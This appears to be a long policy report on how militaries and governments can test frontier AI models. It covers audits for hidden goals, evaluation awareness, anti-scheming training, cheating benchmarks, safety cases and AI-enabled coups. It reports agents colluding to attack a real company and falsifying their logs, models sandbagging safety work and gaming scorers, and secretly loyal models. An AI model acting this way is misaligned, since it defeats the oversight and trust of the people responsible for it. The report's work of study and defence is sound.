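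Auditing models for hidden goals would require only a small staff. Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent 240 hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, auditing 24 new models a year would take 1,152 hours, less than one person's working year. Even if each audit took ten times as long, about six people could do the work. Finding six qualified people would be harder, because most of those who have published on this kind of auditing work for or with the companies they would be auditing.

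The military also has detailed knowledge of how it will use the model, which the supplier usually lacks. This knowledge can make tests more realistic, so that the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. Researchers in a programme run by Anthropic gave an AI auditor the real instructions, tools and code from a model's working environment. In audits for cheating, the auditor's average realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, although the models cheated about as often as before. An army headquarters could give auditors its standing instructions and old field reports to build a realistic test, and have them compare the model's behaviour in that test with its behaviour in an obvious one.

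## Tests of new models before release in 2026

The auditing games used models with goals that researchers had planted, but in 2026 OpenAI had to judge models it meant to sell. In July its agents broke out of an evaluation. In September it shelved a model after alignment tests, and in November it released a later version. These decisions affect the Pentagon because its 30-day period for fielding a new model starts when the developer releases it.

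### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents ran on several models, at least one of them unreleased. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Within five days they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates frontier models.

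The trouble usually started with agents whose tasks were impossible because of a flaw in the benchmark, and who looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Their behaviour was aimed more at getting a passing score than at doing what OpenAI had asked.

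Researchers built ExploitGym to measure capability, but it also revealed something about the agents' intentions. A tester who ran the agents one at a time would probably have learned much less. The formula for failure-free trials assumes that one trial doesn't affect another, but here one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of agents. An army that tests one agent 30,000 times still doesn't know how a thousand copies will behave on a shared network.

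The break-in also happened well before the stage when a developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and monitoring when staff use a model internally, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment at release. Checks at release can't prevent harm during research. Some of the Pentagon's slow security work on ChatGPT therefore looks more worthwhile, since the NSA was searching for ways a model might get out of its environment.

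METR had good access but little time. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". Some of the agents under investigation had also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. For both reasons, the exact counts may be somewhat wrong. The falsifications are also worrying in themselves, because testers normally rely on such records to learn how an agent got its result.

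### A shelved model and its successor

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

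Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra 6.1 had scored poorly on alignment tests. According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task. Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026) also reports that it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks.

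This is good evidence that a developer's tests can stop a release. The decision was expensive for OpenAI, which made it just before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson gives OpenAI credit but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was left to the company, since every developer has a financial reason to release its best model and a less careful one might have gone ahead.

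A military buyer has a narrower reason not to rely on the developer's decision. OpenAI was judging a product for the general public. A rate of deception that is tolerable in a chatbot used to plan holidays could be far too high in a military headquarters, so the Army can't tell from OpenAI's approval whether a model's rate is low enough for military use.

OpenAI said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model (the model as it stands before the later stages of training). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. Retraining may well have cured the faults, but repeated attempts also make a pass less informative. Suppose a fault survives every round of retraining, and the tests have a 70% chance of catching it each time. The chance that a faulty version passes at least once in three rounds is

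1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

It would be higher still if the developer trained the model on cases like those in the tests, because the model could learn to pass the tests while keeping the fault. The best remedy is a test that the developer has never seen. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security start-up, uses questions that the company keeps private for this reason. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often of the 20 models in the tracker's comparison, which suggests that at least part of the improvement was real.

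### How test recognition distorts the results

Even a private test is of little use if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Researchers measure this evaluation awareness in several ways, but no method captures it fully.

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises tests is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers and count how often it mentions that the situation looks like a test. This gives a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Researchers can also show a model records of conversations and ask which came from tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,000 examples from 61 collections. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, against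 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. That model is now old, and newer ones may well do better. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether it acts differently.

The effect on a clean result can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r in real use, recognises a share a of its tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Testers will then measure

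(1 − a) × r

If r is 5% and a is 90%, testers will measure 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. In 300 trials, they would see no misbehaviour about 22% of the time. Normally, 300 clean trials are enough to rule out a rate above 1%, but here only about 30 of them count, which is enough to rule out only a rate above 10%. Testers can't correct the measured rate by dividing it by 1 − a, because they don't know a.

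Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated cyber evaluations, with other language models playing the outside world, to see whether it would attack anything outside its assignment. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Constantin (2026) reports that it ran supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, in 29.2% of the simulations (*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

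GPT-6 Astra often appeared to know that it was in a simulation. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack as a player does in a game, so the 29.2% figure could overstate what it would do in the real world. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the results concerning, according to Jackson, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had said were real. Kirk's argument is stronger, because the July agents attacked a real company while knowing that they were in an evaluation. A model that mistook a real military operation for an exercise would be just as dangerous, and it could make that mistake because exercises are designed to look like operations.

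AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt, so the rate it measured doesn't apply to the public product. That rate may be a better guide to some military versions, since the Pentagon wants suppliers to permit all lawful uses, including offensive cyber operations, and might not want those classifiers on.

An army can avoid some of the problem by testing a model on live work. The invented headquarters could run its summary tool every night for three months, withhold the summaries from the commander and have analysts compare them with the four hundred reports. The tool would receive real reports in the usual format, so nothing in them would show that it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related method, in which the company forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment with its internal use of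 its coding tool. Testing on live work is harder with agents that act, because an agent may notice that its orders have no effect.

### Training against scheming

Developers can also try to train models not to scheme. In the best-known attempt, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for scheming, taught two OpenAI models to read written principles against deception and reason about them before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports how often the models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. The rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

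Covert actions fell more than thirtyfold, but the models often wrote that they were probably being tested. Schoen and colleagues altered the models' reasoning to see whether this belief affected their behavior. The models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested and more when they didn't. The researchers therefore could not rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement.

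Better recognition of tests probably doesn't explain all of the fall in misbehaviour. By the formula above, if the training had changed only the model's ability to recognise tests, the trained model would have had to recognise 97% of the tests that the original had missed. Training on principles against deception seems unlikely to cause such a large change. But an official deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know how often it misbehaves in real use, and the experiment can't establish that rate. Further red-teaming still found misbehaviour, including in a model that the researchers had earlier given a hidden goal.

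The training rewards good behaviour, which creates a further difficulty if a model reasons about the training itself. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported such reasoning in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. In rare cases GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, considered without prompting how its actions during training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. But Apollo warns that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve a bad goal, by behaving well during training so that the developer had no reason to change it.

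Researchers noticed this because GLM-5.3 wrote its reasoning in readable words. Schoen and colleagues also relied on models' written reasoning, and expected it to become less dependable as evidence as it departs from ordinary English. Monitors can also miss misbehaviour in a model already on the market. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to catch the model quietly underperforming on safety research tasks.

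### How often agents cheat

Cheating is easier to measure than scheming, because an agent that cheats usually leaves visible evidence. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports on an AISI study of five frontier models in cyber tasks. All five cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. AISI used an AI monitor to search the records for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

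In December Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models, so buyers could compare suppliers. It tested the models as agents in 25 scenarios across 11 settings and ran each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table gives results for model families that the Pentagon has used.

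| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the supplier's name is a poor guide to how a model behaves, and a contracting officer needs to know the exact version. The newer Gemini models also did better than the older one, which adds to the case for replacing models quickly.

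The small differences in the table may be due to chance. Faisal reports that the true rate for another Anthropic model, which also scored 4.1%, could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Repeating a scenario also doesn't test a model in a new situation. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent might face, a model that never cheated in them could still cheat in up to 11% of the others.

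The Pentagon's agents may also behave differently from those Gray Swan tested. Their models may be older versions or have had extra training for government work, as Claude Gov did, and they run with different instructions, tools and safeguards. Gray Swan's rates are therefore a reason to ask a supplier questions, such as whether it has run a similar test on the military version, but they can't replace a test of that version. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

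### The government's voluntary programme

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary programme for testing frontier models before release. Officials build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, and any model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the model's developer for up to 30 days' access before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

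The director of the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It recommends that independent research centres that already work for the government, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, assess the models, while officials still make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and no income from the developers. This would add a step, but a second opinion on a secret test is worth the small added burden.

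The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies are taking part in the voluntary programme, DiMolfetta reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Without that list, the programme is hard to judge, because the developers most worth testing may stay out. In August, Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that the White House was also preparing secret safety measures with companies, and that lawmakers had attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc".

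Under the order, whether a model reaches the threshold depends on how well it can hack, not on whether it obeys or deceives its user. This is reasonable for a programme meant to protect the country's networks, but it gives a military user little help. AISI has tested both ability and behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. Its simulations measured whether the model would attack without permission. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models were able to break into a realistic company network with no deliberately planted way in.

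The programme could still give the Pentagon's testers more time, which they badly need. If the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, shared its early access, testers could have up to 30 days before a covered model's release as well as the 30 days after it. They could use the extra time to try the model on military paperwork or to look for the faults that GPT-6.1 Astra showed. The developers would have to agree, since they are offering access for a cyber test.

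### Other government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, also evaluates frontier models. When CAISI used an AI tool to search the records of its own agent tests, it found several cases of cheating. Some agents had obtained the solution from a source they were not supposed to use, and others had exploited a gap in the scoring. This matters even to an official who cares only about reliability, because an agent that looks up the answer gets a high score for a task it may be unable to do in the field, where there is no answer to look up.

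The presidential memorandum of June required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to have common methods for testing AI by 3 October. It is unclear whether they met the deadline, since they could have submitted the methods as required without publishing them. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, has also been looking for a system for testing AI. None of the checks in this table measures reliability on military tasks, but that system might.

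| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's alignment tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Intentions |
| AISI's simulated cyber evaluations | Intentions |
| Gray Swan's cheating benchmark | Intentions, where the cheating is visible |
| AISI's test on a company network | Cyber capability |
| Executive Order 14409's classified benchmark | Cyber capability |
| CAISI's search for cheating | Whether capability scores can be trusted |
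| Security tests for GenAI.mil | Security of the model's environment |

A private company, a British institute and a start-up, rather than American officials, run the three checks on intentions. None of the three organisations designed its test for military work.

### Bills that would make testing compulsory

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found more unauthorised attacks than in earlier models. OpenAI released it anyway, with its classifiers on. That may have been the right decision, but AISI had no power to decide otherwise. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

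Three proposals in Congress would let the American government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. None had become law by early December.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most direct proposal because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on how the regulator used its power to block a model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. Those evaluators could best check a model's intentions if they could also see its training records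 and internal workings.

All three would help the Pentagon only indirectly. A regulator would ask whether a model is safe to release, but the Army would still have to find out whether the model leaves things out of summaries. If the duty to test applies only to models released to the public, a version that a developer makes only for the military might be exempt.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the bills' chances, though President Trump would still have to sign them or Congress would have to override a veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, in mid-2028 at the earliest.

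## Safety cases for military AI

Before a military relies on an AI model, someone has to judge whether assurances such as clean test runs, an audit report and the supplier's promises are enough for the job. British industry and the British armed forces have long made such judgments with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

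### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this aircraft is acceptably safe to fly on patrol". Its author splits that claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, for instance that fuel can't reach a hot pipe, and keeps splitting until a test, a calculation or an inspection can support each one directly. Someone who had no part in building the system then looks for steps that don't follow and evidence that is too weak. Finally, the person who would answer for an accident decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

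A test report might state that a model made no serious mistake in 300 trials. In a safety case, the author also has to explain why trials on last year's reports help a commander judge how the model will handle next month's.

Nuclear operators were early users of safety cases. After a reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire in 1957, Parliament made civil operators obtain licences, and inspectors came to expect a written safety case for each plant. In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. The public inquiry led Britain to adopt safety cases for the whole offshore industry, as *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recounts. Officials in aviation and defence also use safety cases when deciding whether a system may enter service.

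### What the British rule requires

Since November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936) has required project teams to include the particular risks of AI in the safety case for the wider system. It doesn't require a separate safety case for every model, but teams must produce much of the evidence that one would need.

| Stage | What the team must do |
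|---|---|
| Start | Assess the ethical risks and give the use a risk rating |
| Design | Analyse hazards, define the operating conditions and set performance targets |
| Before use | Show that the AI works across those conditions and at their limits, and behaves safely outside them |
| Handover | Make sure the receiving organisation understands and accepts the risk |
| In service | Monitor performance and watch for changed conditions |
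| After an update | Test both old and new behaviour |

The rating determines who must approve the project. A service or agency can approve minor and moderate risks itself, major ones go to a defence-wide committee, and critical ones go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. But the rating measures the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. A dangerous system with untested safeguards could therefore get a low rating and avoid senior review.

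JSP 936 is broader than the Pentagon's 2024 testing manual because its examples include generative AI and reinforcement learning. However, it exempts common office tools when little depends on their output. It also warns that a language model's believable mistakes can lead people to make poor decisions.

The directive requires teams to look for poisoned training data and unwanted bias but, like the American directive on autonomous weapons, doesn't require them to check whether a model might have hidden goals of its own. It accepts that nobody may be able to explain a particular output, on the grounds that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems". That is sensible for a system that performs the same way in tests and in use, but a scheming model might not.

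### What is known of its use

The UK Ministry of Defence called its rule an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Each part of the ministry had to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and report on its compliance every year. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) names 17 organisations that have done so, from the Army to the company that builds nuclear warheads, and describes the work as at a "formative stage". The officers check that procedures exist, but they don't test or certify systems. They all reported that a shortage of qualified people was the most significant problem.

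Officials interviewed for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) similarly described the ministry's ability to check AI as "nascent" and "not mature". One said colleagues regard such checking as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and value it less than delivery.

The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook with templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and known limits, according to Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*. The ministry has also set up the AI Model Arena, where suppliers' models compete on military tasks. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) notes that the arena has not been made permanent, and recommends that the ministry publish how much evidence is adequate at each level of risk. Such guidance has been needed more since April 2026, when the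 ministry opened a three-month fast-track process for buying software and AI. Larger contracts had previously taken six and a half years on average.

The ministry does not appear to have published a full safety case for any AI system, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the rule is in practice. JSP 936 was due for its first two-yearly review by November 2026.

### Scheming and the American principles

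Two of the Pentagon's principles for AI are that it should be reliable and governable. A reliable model dependably does what its designers intended and avoids undesirable behavior, and a governable one can be switched off if it misbehaves. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, argue that scheming undermines both. If a model may be scheming, good test results don't show that it is reliable. An off switch is useful only if somebody sees a reason to press it, which a scheming model would try to prevent.

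Pistillo and Stix know of no test that can positively show that a model will behave as intended. Testers can only look for signs that it won't, which they compare to a background check. They make four recommendations:

- Test for scheming directly, including sabotage, lying, secret leaks and deliberate underperformance, and separately test the controls meant to contain a scheming model.
- Start in a controlled setting, then repeat the tests in realistic conditions, beginning with unclassified work where little is at stake.
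- Set acceptable failure rates before testing, and compare the results with them afterwards.
- Until official guidance exists, write these rates into contracts for prototypes, so that a company wins the production contract only if its model meets them.

To test controls, people act as a misaligned model and try to get past the monitors, access limits and human approvals. The result means little unless they are at least as good at evasion as the model would be.

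The third recommendation is valuable even though Pistillo and Stix admit that nobody can yet justify a precise threshold. Officers in Gaza reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold when they ran out of targets, and an official with a deadline could lower a test's threshold in the same way if no one had fixed it beforehand. The fourth recommendation matters most for models built only for the military, because independent researchers will never get to examine them. Pistillo and Stix both work for Apollo Research, which would benefit if the Pentagon required such tests.

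### Whether a model is like a cleared employee

Governments give secrets to people whose intentions they can't directly observe. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose extending the insider-risk rules for these people to AI models. US agencies define insider risk as requiring authorised access and an action that damages national security, whether or not the insider means harm. Models on classified networks have that access, and in experiments some models have leaked information, blackmailed people and sabotaged work. But most existing rules refer to a "person" or "personnel", so programmes to catch insiders may not cover models.

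Pistillo and colleagues propose testing each model in the setting where it will be used, monitoring it continuously and limiting the harm it could do if it evaded both. They also want agencies to define in advance what behaviour would cause a model to lose its access.

The comparison between AI models and cleared analysts holds best for the precautions an agency takes in case vetting fails. The agency limits what an analyst can open, logs what the analyst does and requires a second person for the most dangerous steps. Vetting sometimes does fail, as it did with Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who sold secrets to Moscow over two decades. The same precautions work on a model without anyone having to establish its goals.

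Pistillo and colleagues' claim that the two risks are "functionally indistinguishable" is less convincing. Fear of prison deters many employees, but no known threat would reliably deter a model. Vetting officers examine a person's debts, foreign contacts and past conduct, while a model has no private life to investigate. However, testers can put the same model through 10,000 invented temptations and reset it after each one.

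A disloyal analyst works in one office, but forty headquarters may use copies of the same model, all with the same fault. A security clearance also covers the same person for years, whereas an update replaces a model overnight with a similar but different one that keeps the same access.

Human insiders and AI models also differ in how they can do harm. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden carried files out of secure buildings, and monitoring software can look for unusual downloads of that kind. For a model, reading four hundred secret reports a night is normal use, and on a closed network it has few ways to send them anywhere. It could do more damage by giving its users distorted information, which software built to catch leaks would not detect.

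### A safety case for an intelligence summary tool

Suppose the invented army headquarters runs its summary tool on a secret network. The top claim might read:

*Version 4 of the tool, summarising this headquarters' field reports on its secret network, will give the commander no more than one seriously misleading summary in 10,000, provided that an analyst makes the morning check.*

Trials alone would have to include 30,000 summaries without a failure. In a safety case, the author can combine different kinds of evidence. For the morning check, a simple keyword search lists every report that mentions tanks, artillery or chemical weapons, and an analyst makes sure that the summary covers them. If the tool produces a seriously misleading summary at most once in 1,000 times, and the check misses at most one in ten of those, the rate that reaches the commander is at most

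1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

Under the rule for failure-free trials, establishing the first figure takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and establishing the second takes about 30 planted errors, all of which the analyst must catch. At ten minutes a summary, the 3,000 trials take 500 hours instead of 5,000. Each figure holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

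| Claim | Evidence | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| The tool seriously misleads at most once in 1,000 summaries | 3,000 past nights from forty headquarters, with no failure | Start again |
| The morning check misses at most one error in ten | 30 planted errors, all caught | Repeat with errors typical of the new version |
| The tool behaves in use as it does in tests and serves no other goal | An audit, the training records, and 90 nights of live summaries withheld from the commander | Start again |
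| The tool can affect nothing but the summary | Network settings that a red team failed to get round | Repeat the red team's attack |
| The network runs the tested version | Matching hashes | Compare new hashes |

The third claim is the weakest. An audit can miss a hidden goal, and 90 clean nights rule out only a failure rate above about 3%. The first two claims also depend on it, because the multiplication assumes that the analyst catches the tool's real errors as often as the planted ones. If the tool leaves out reports the commander doesn't want to hear, the analyst may dismiss them even when they are flagged, because the analyst also believes the village is empty. If the check misses half of such errors, the rate rises to one in 2,000. The keyword search would never catch a softened casualty estimate.

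The author could respond by narrowing the claim so that staff use the summary to decide which reports to read first, but not where to advance. This would fit JSP 936, which recommends that operators have other sources of information and that experts check AI output used in risky decisions. The author could also argue, as the directive allows, that the tool is no riskier than the people it replaces. The headquarters would then need to know how often its own officers write misleading summaries, which few organisations have measured.

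Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified reports is classified at least as highly as those reports. Whoever challenges its safety case therefore needs a security clearance, which leaves even fewer qualified people to examine it.

If the supplier updates the model every month, repeating the 3,000 trials each time would take about three analysts working full time. CSIS proposes a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same task, and a full review for material changes. This would save a lot of work, but retraining can change a model unpredictably, so someone has to test an update before calling it routine. A smaller fixed set of trials could be used for this test, if the supplier never sees them.

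The safety case can also become invalid without an update, for instance when intercepted radio traffic starts to appear among the field reports. If the tool gained the ability to order drone flights, the headquarters would need an entirely new case. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists "evidence currency" and "objective stability" among the assumptions that agentic systems put in doubt.

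### The Nimrod inquiry and other objections

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

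Critics conclude from the case of the Nimrod aircraft that a safety case can turn into paperwork that replaces evidence, and that an author who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice whatever supports that conclusion. People could easily assume that a chatbot with a million users is safe because of its record of use, as they did with the Nimrod.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have the people who operate the aircraft do more of the work. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) addresses bias by having authors search for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might be wrong, and record the evidence against each claim. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee real scrutiny, since the Nimrod also had an independent adviser on paper. A military could test whether reviewers read the safety cases they sign by occasionally planting a serious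 flaw in one and seeing who reports it.

Another complaint is that two competent reviewers can read the same case and disagree. Participants in a German project on certifying AI raised this in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). Official guidance doesn't settle such disagreements. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on checking AI and found that they leave important choices of measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. Published minimums, which CSIS recommends, would narrow those choices. The German project also discussed letting suppliers hide the inner part of their argument to protect trade secrets. For a language model, the hidden part would probably contain the claim about the model's goals, which is the claim that most needs to be challenged.

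The hardest objection to answer is that experts have no accepted evidence that a model's intentions are good. Pistillo and Stix suggest that developers might one day have to show in a safety case both that a model is unlikely to be misaligned and that it is unlikely to cause harm even if it is. The overall risk is the product of these two probabilities, so strong controls can make up for weak evidence about the model's goals. For example, if auditors can say only that the chance of misalignment is below 10%, the controls must keep the chance of harm from a misaligned model below 1% to bring the overall risk below one in 1,000.

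This works best where a model has little access and people have time to check its output. It works badly for a model that must act within seconds across many systems, because most of the controls would stop the model from doing its job. Under JSP 936, "AI must not be adopted" for uses where the remaining doubts present too much risk.

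## How unchecked reliance on AI could help a small group seize power

A safety case can show that a system does what its users want, but this offers no protection if one of those users wants to overthrow the government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they considered this far beyond existing AI.

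### Why coups have needed many people

Nobody can seize a country alone. People have to drive the tanks and guard the parliament, and officials have to come to work the next morning. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out, but even one battalion contains hundreds of people who can refuse.

Soldiers have stopped coups by refusing orders. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) gives the example of Moscow in 1991, when plotters ordered the Alpha Group special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible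 government deployment of AI*.

Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, and each has a 70% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If machines that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 0.7², or 49%. In practice, commanders watch one another, so a plot that seems to be failing loses support quickly. The first few refusals therefore matter most, and machines that always obey would never refuse.

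### Systems openly loyal to a leader

A head of state or a senior general could use AI to seize power without hiding anything. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, a military buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders.

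Testers could find out fairly easily whether the robots would obey an illegal order by giving them one in a simulation. This takes much less skill than finding a hidden goal. But the person with the most authority over the tests may not want anyone to run that one. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't clearly require it either. The directive is meant to prevent attacks that commanders did not intend, and a coup ordered by a general would be intended. A robot that surrounded the parliament exactly as ordered would be reliable and would have the intentions its user assumed.

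Soldiers would normally stop such an order by refusing to carry it out, backed by courts that declare it illegal and a legislature that controls the army's funding. But courts and legislatures also depend on people to carry out their decisions, so a judge's ruling has little effect if the only armed force in the capital obeys the president.

Replacing civil servants with AI could also remove a check on power, because human officials can delay an improper order, resign or tell a journalist. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce every minor tax and planning rule against opponents while ignoring the same offences by friends.

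### Secret loyalties

The head of an AI company is best placed to create a secret loyalty, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign intelligence service might also manage it. A chief executive could replace most of the company's engineers with AI systems that follow instructions, then tell those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. Once later generations of the company's models design or control military equipment, he could order them to help him seize power.

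For this to work, both the company's internal controls and the buyer's audit have to fail. Engineers would normally notice a strange change to the training code and could report it, but in this scenario most of them are gone. Military testers would examine the model next, but as the auditing experiments showed, testers who can only talk to a model may well miss a hidden loyalty. By the time the army examines the product, the company's loyal models may also have spent months preparing it to pass.

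*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a commercial frontier model regularly looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is an early sign of the risk. It is far from a coup, and people noticed it, but it shows that a model used by the public can favour one person's opinions without its users being told.

Banerjee (2026) thinks defenders have structural advantages, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* That seems plausible while people still work in AI companies, because a plotter has to get past every log, reviewer and test, any of which could expose the plot. The advantage shrinks if AI systems take over the reviewing too.

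### Exclusive access to powerful AI

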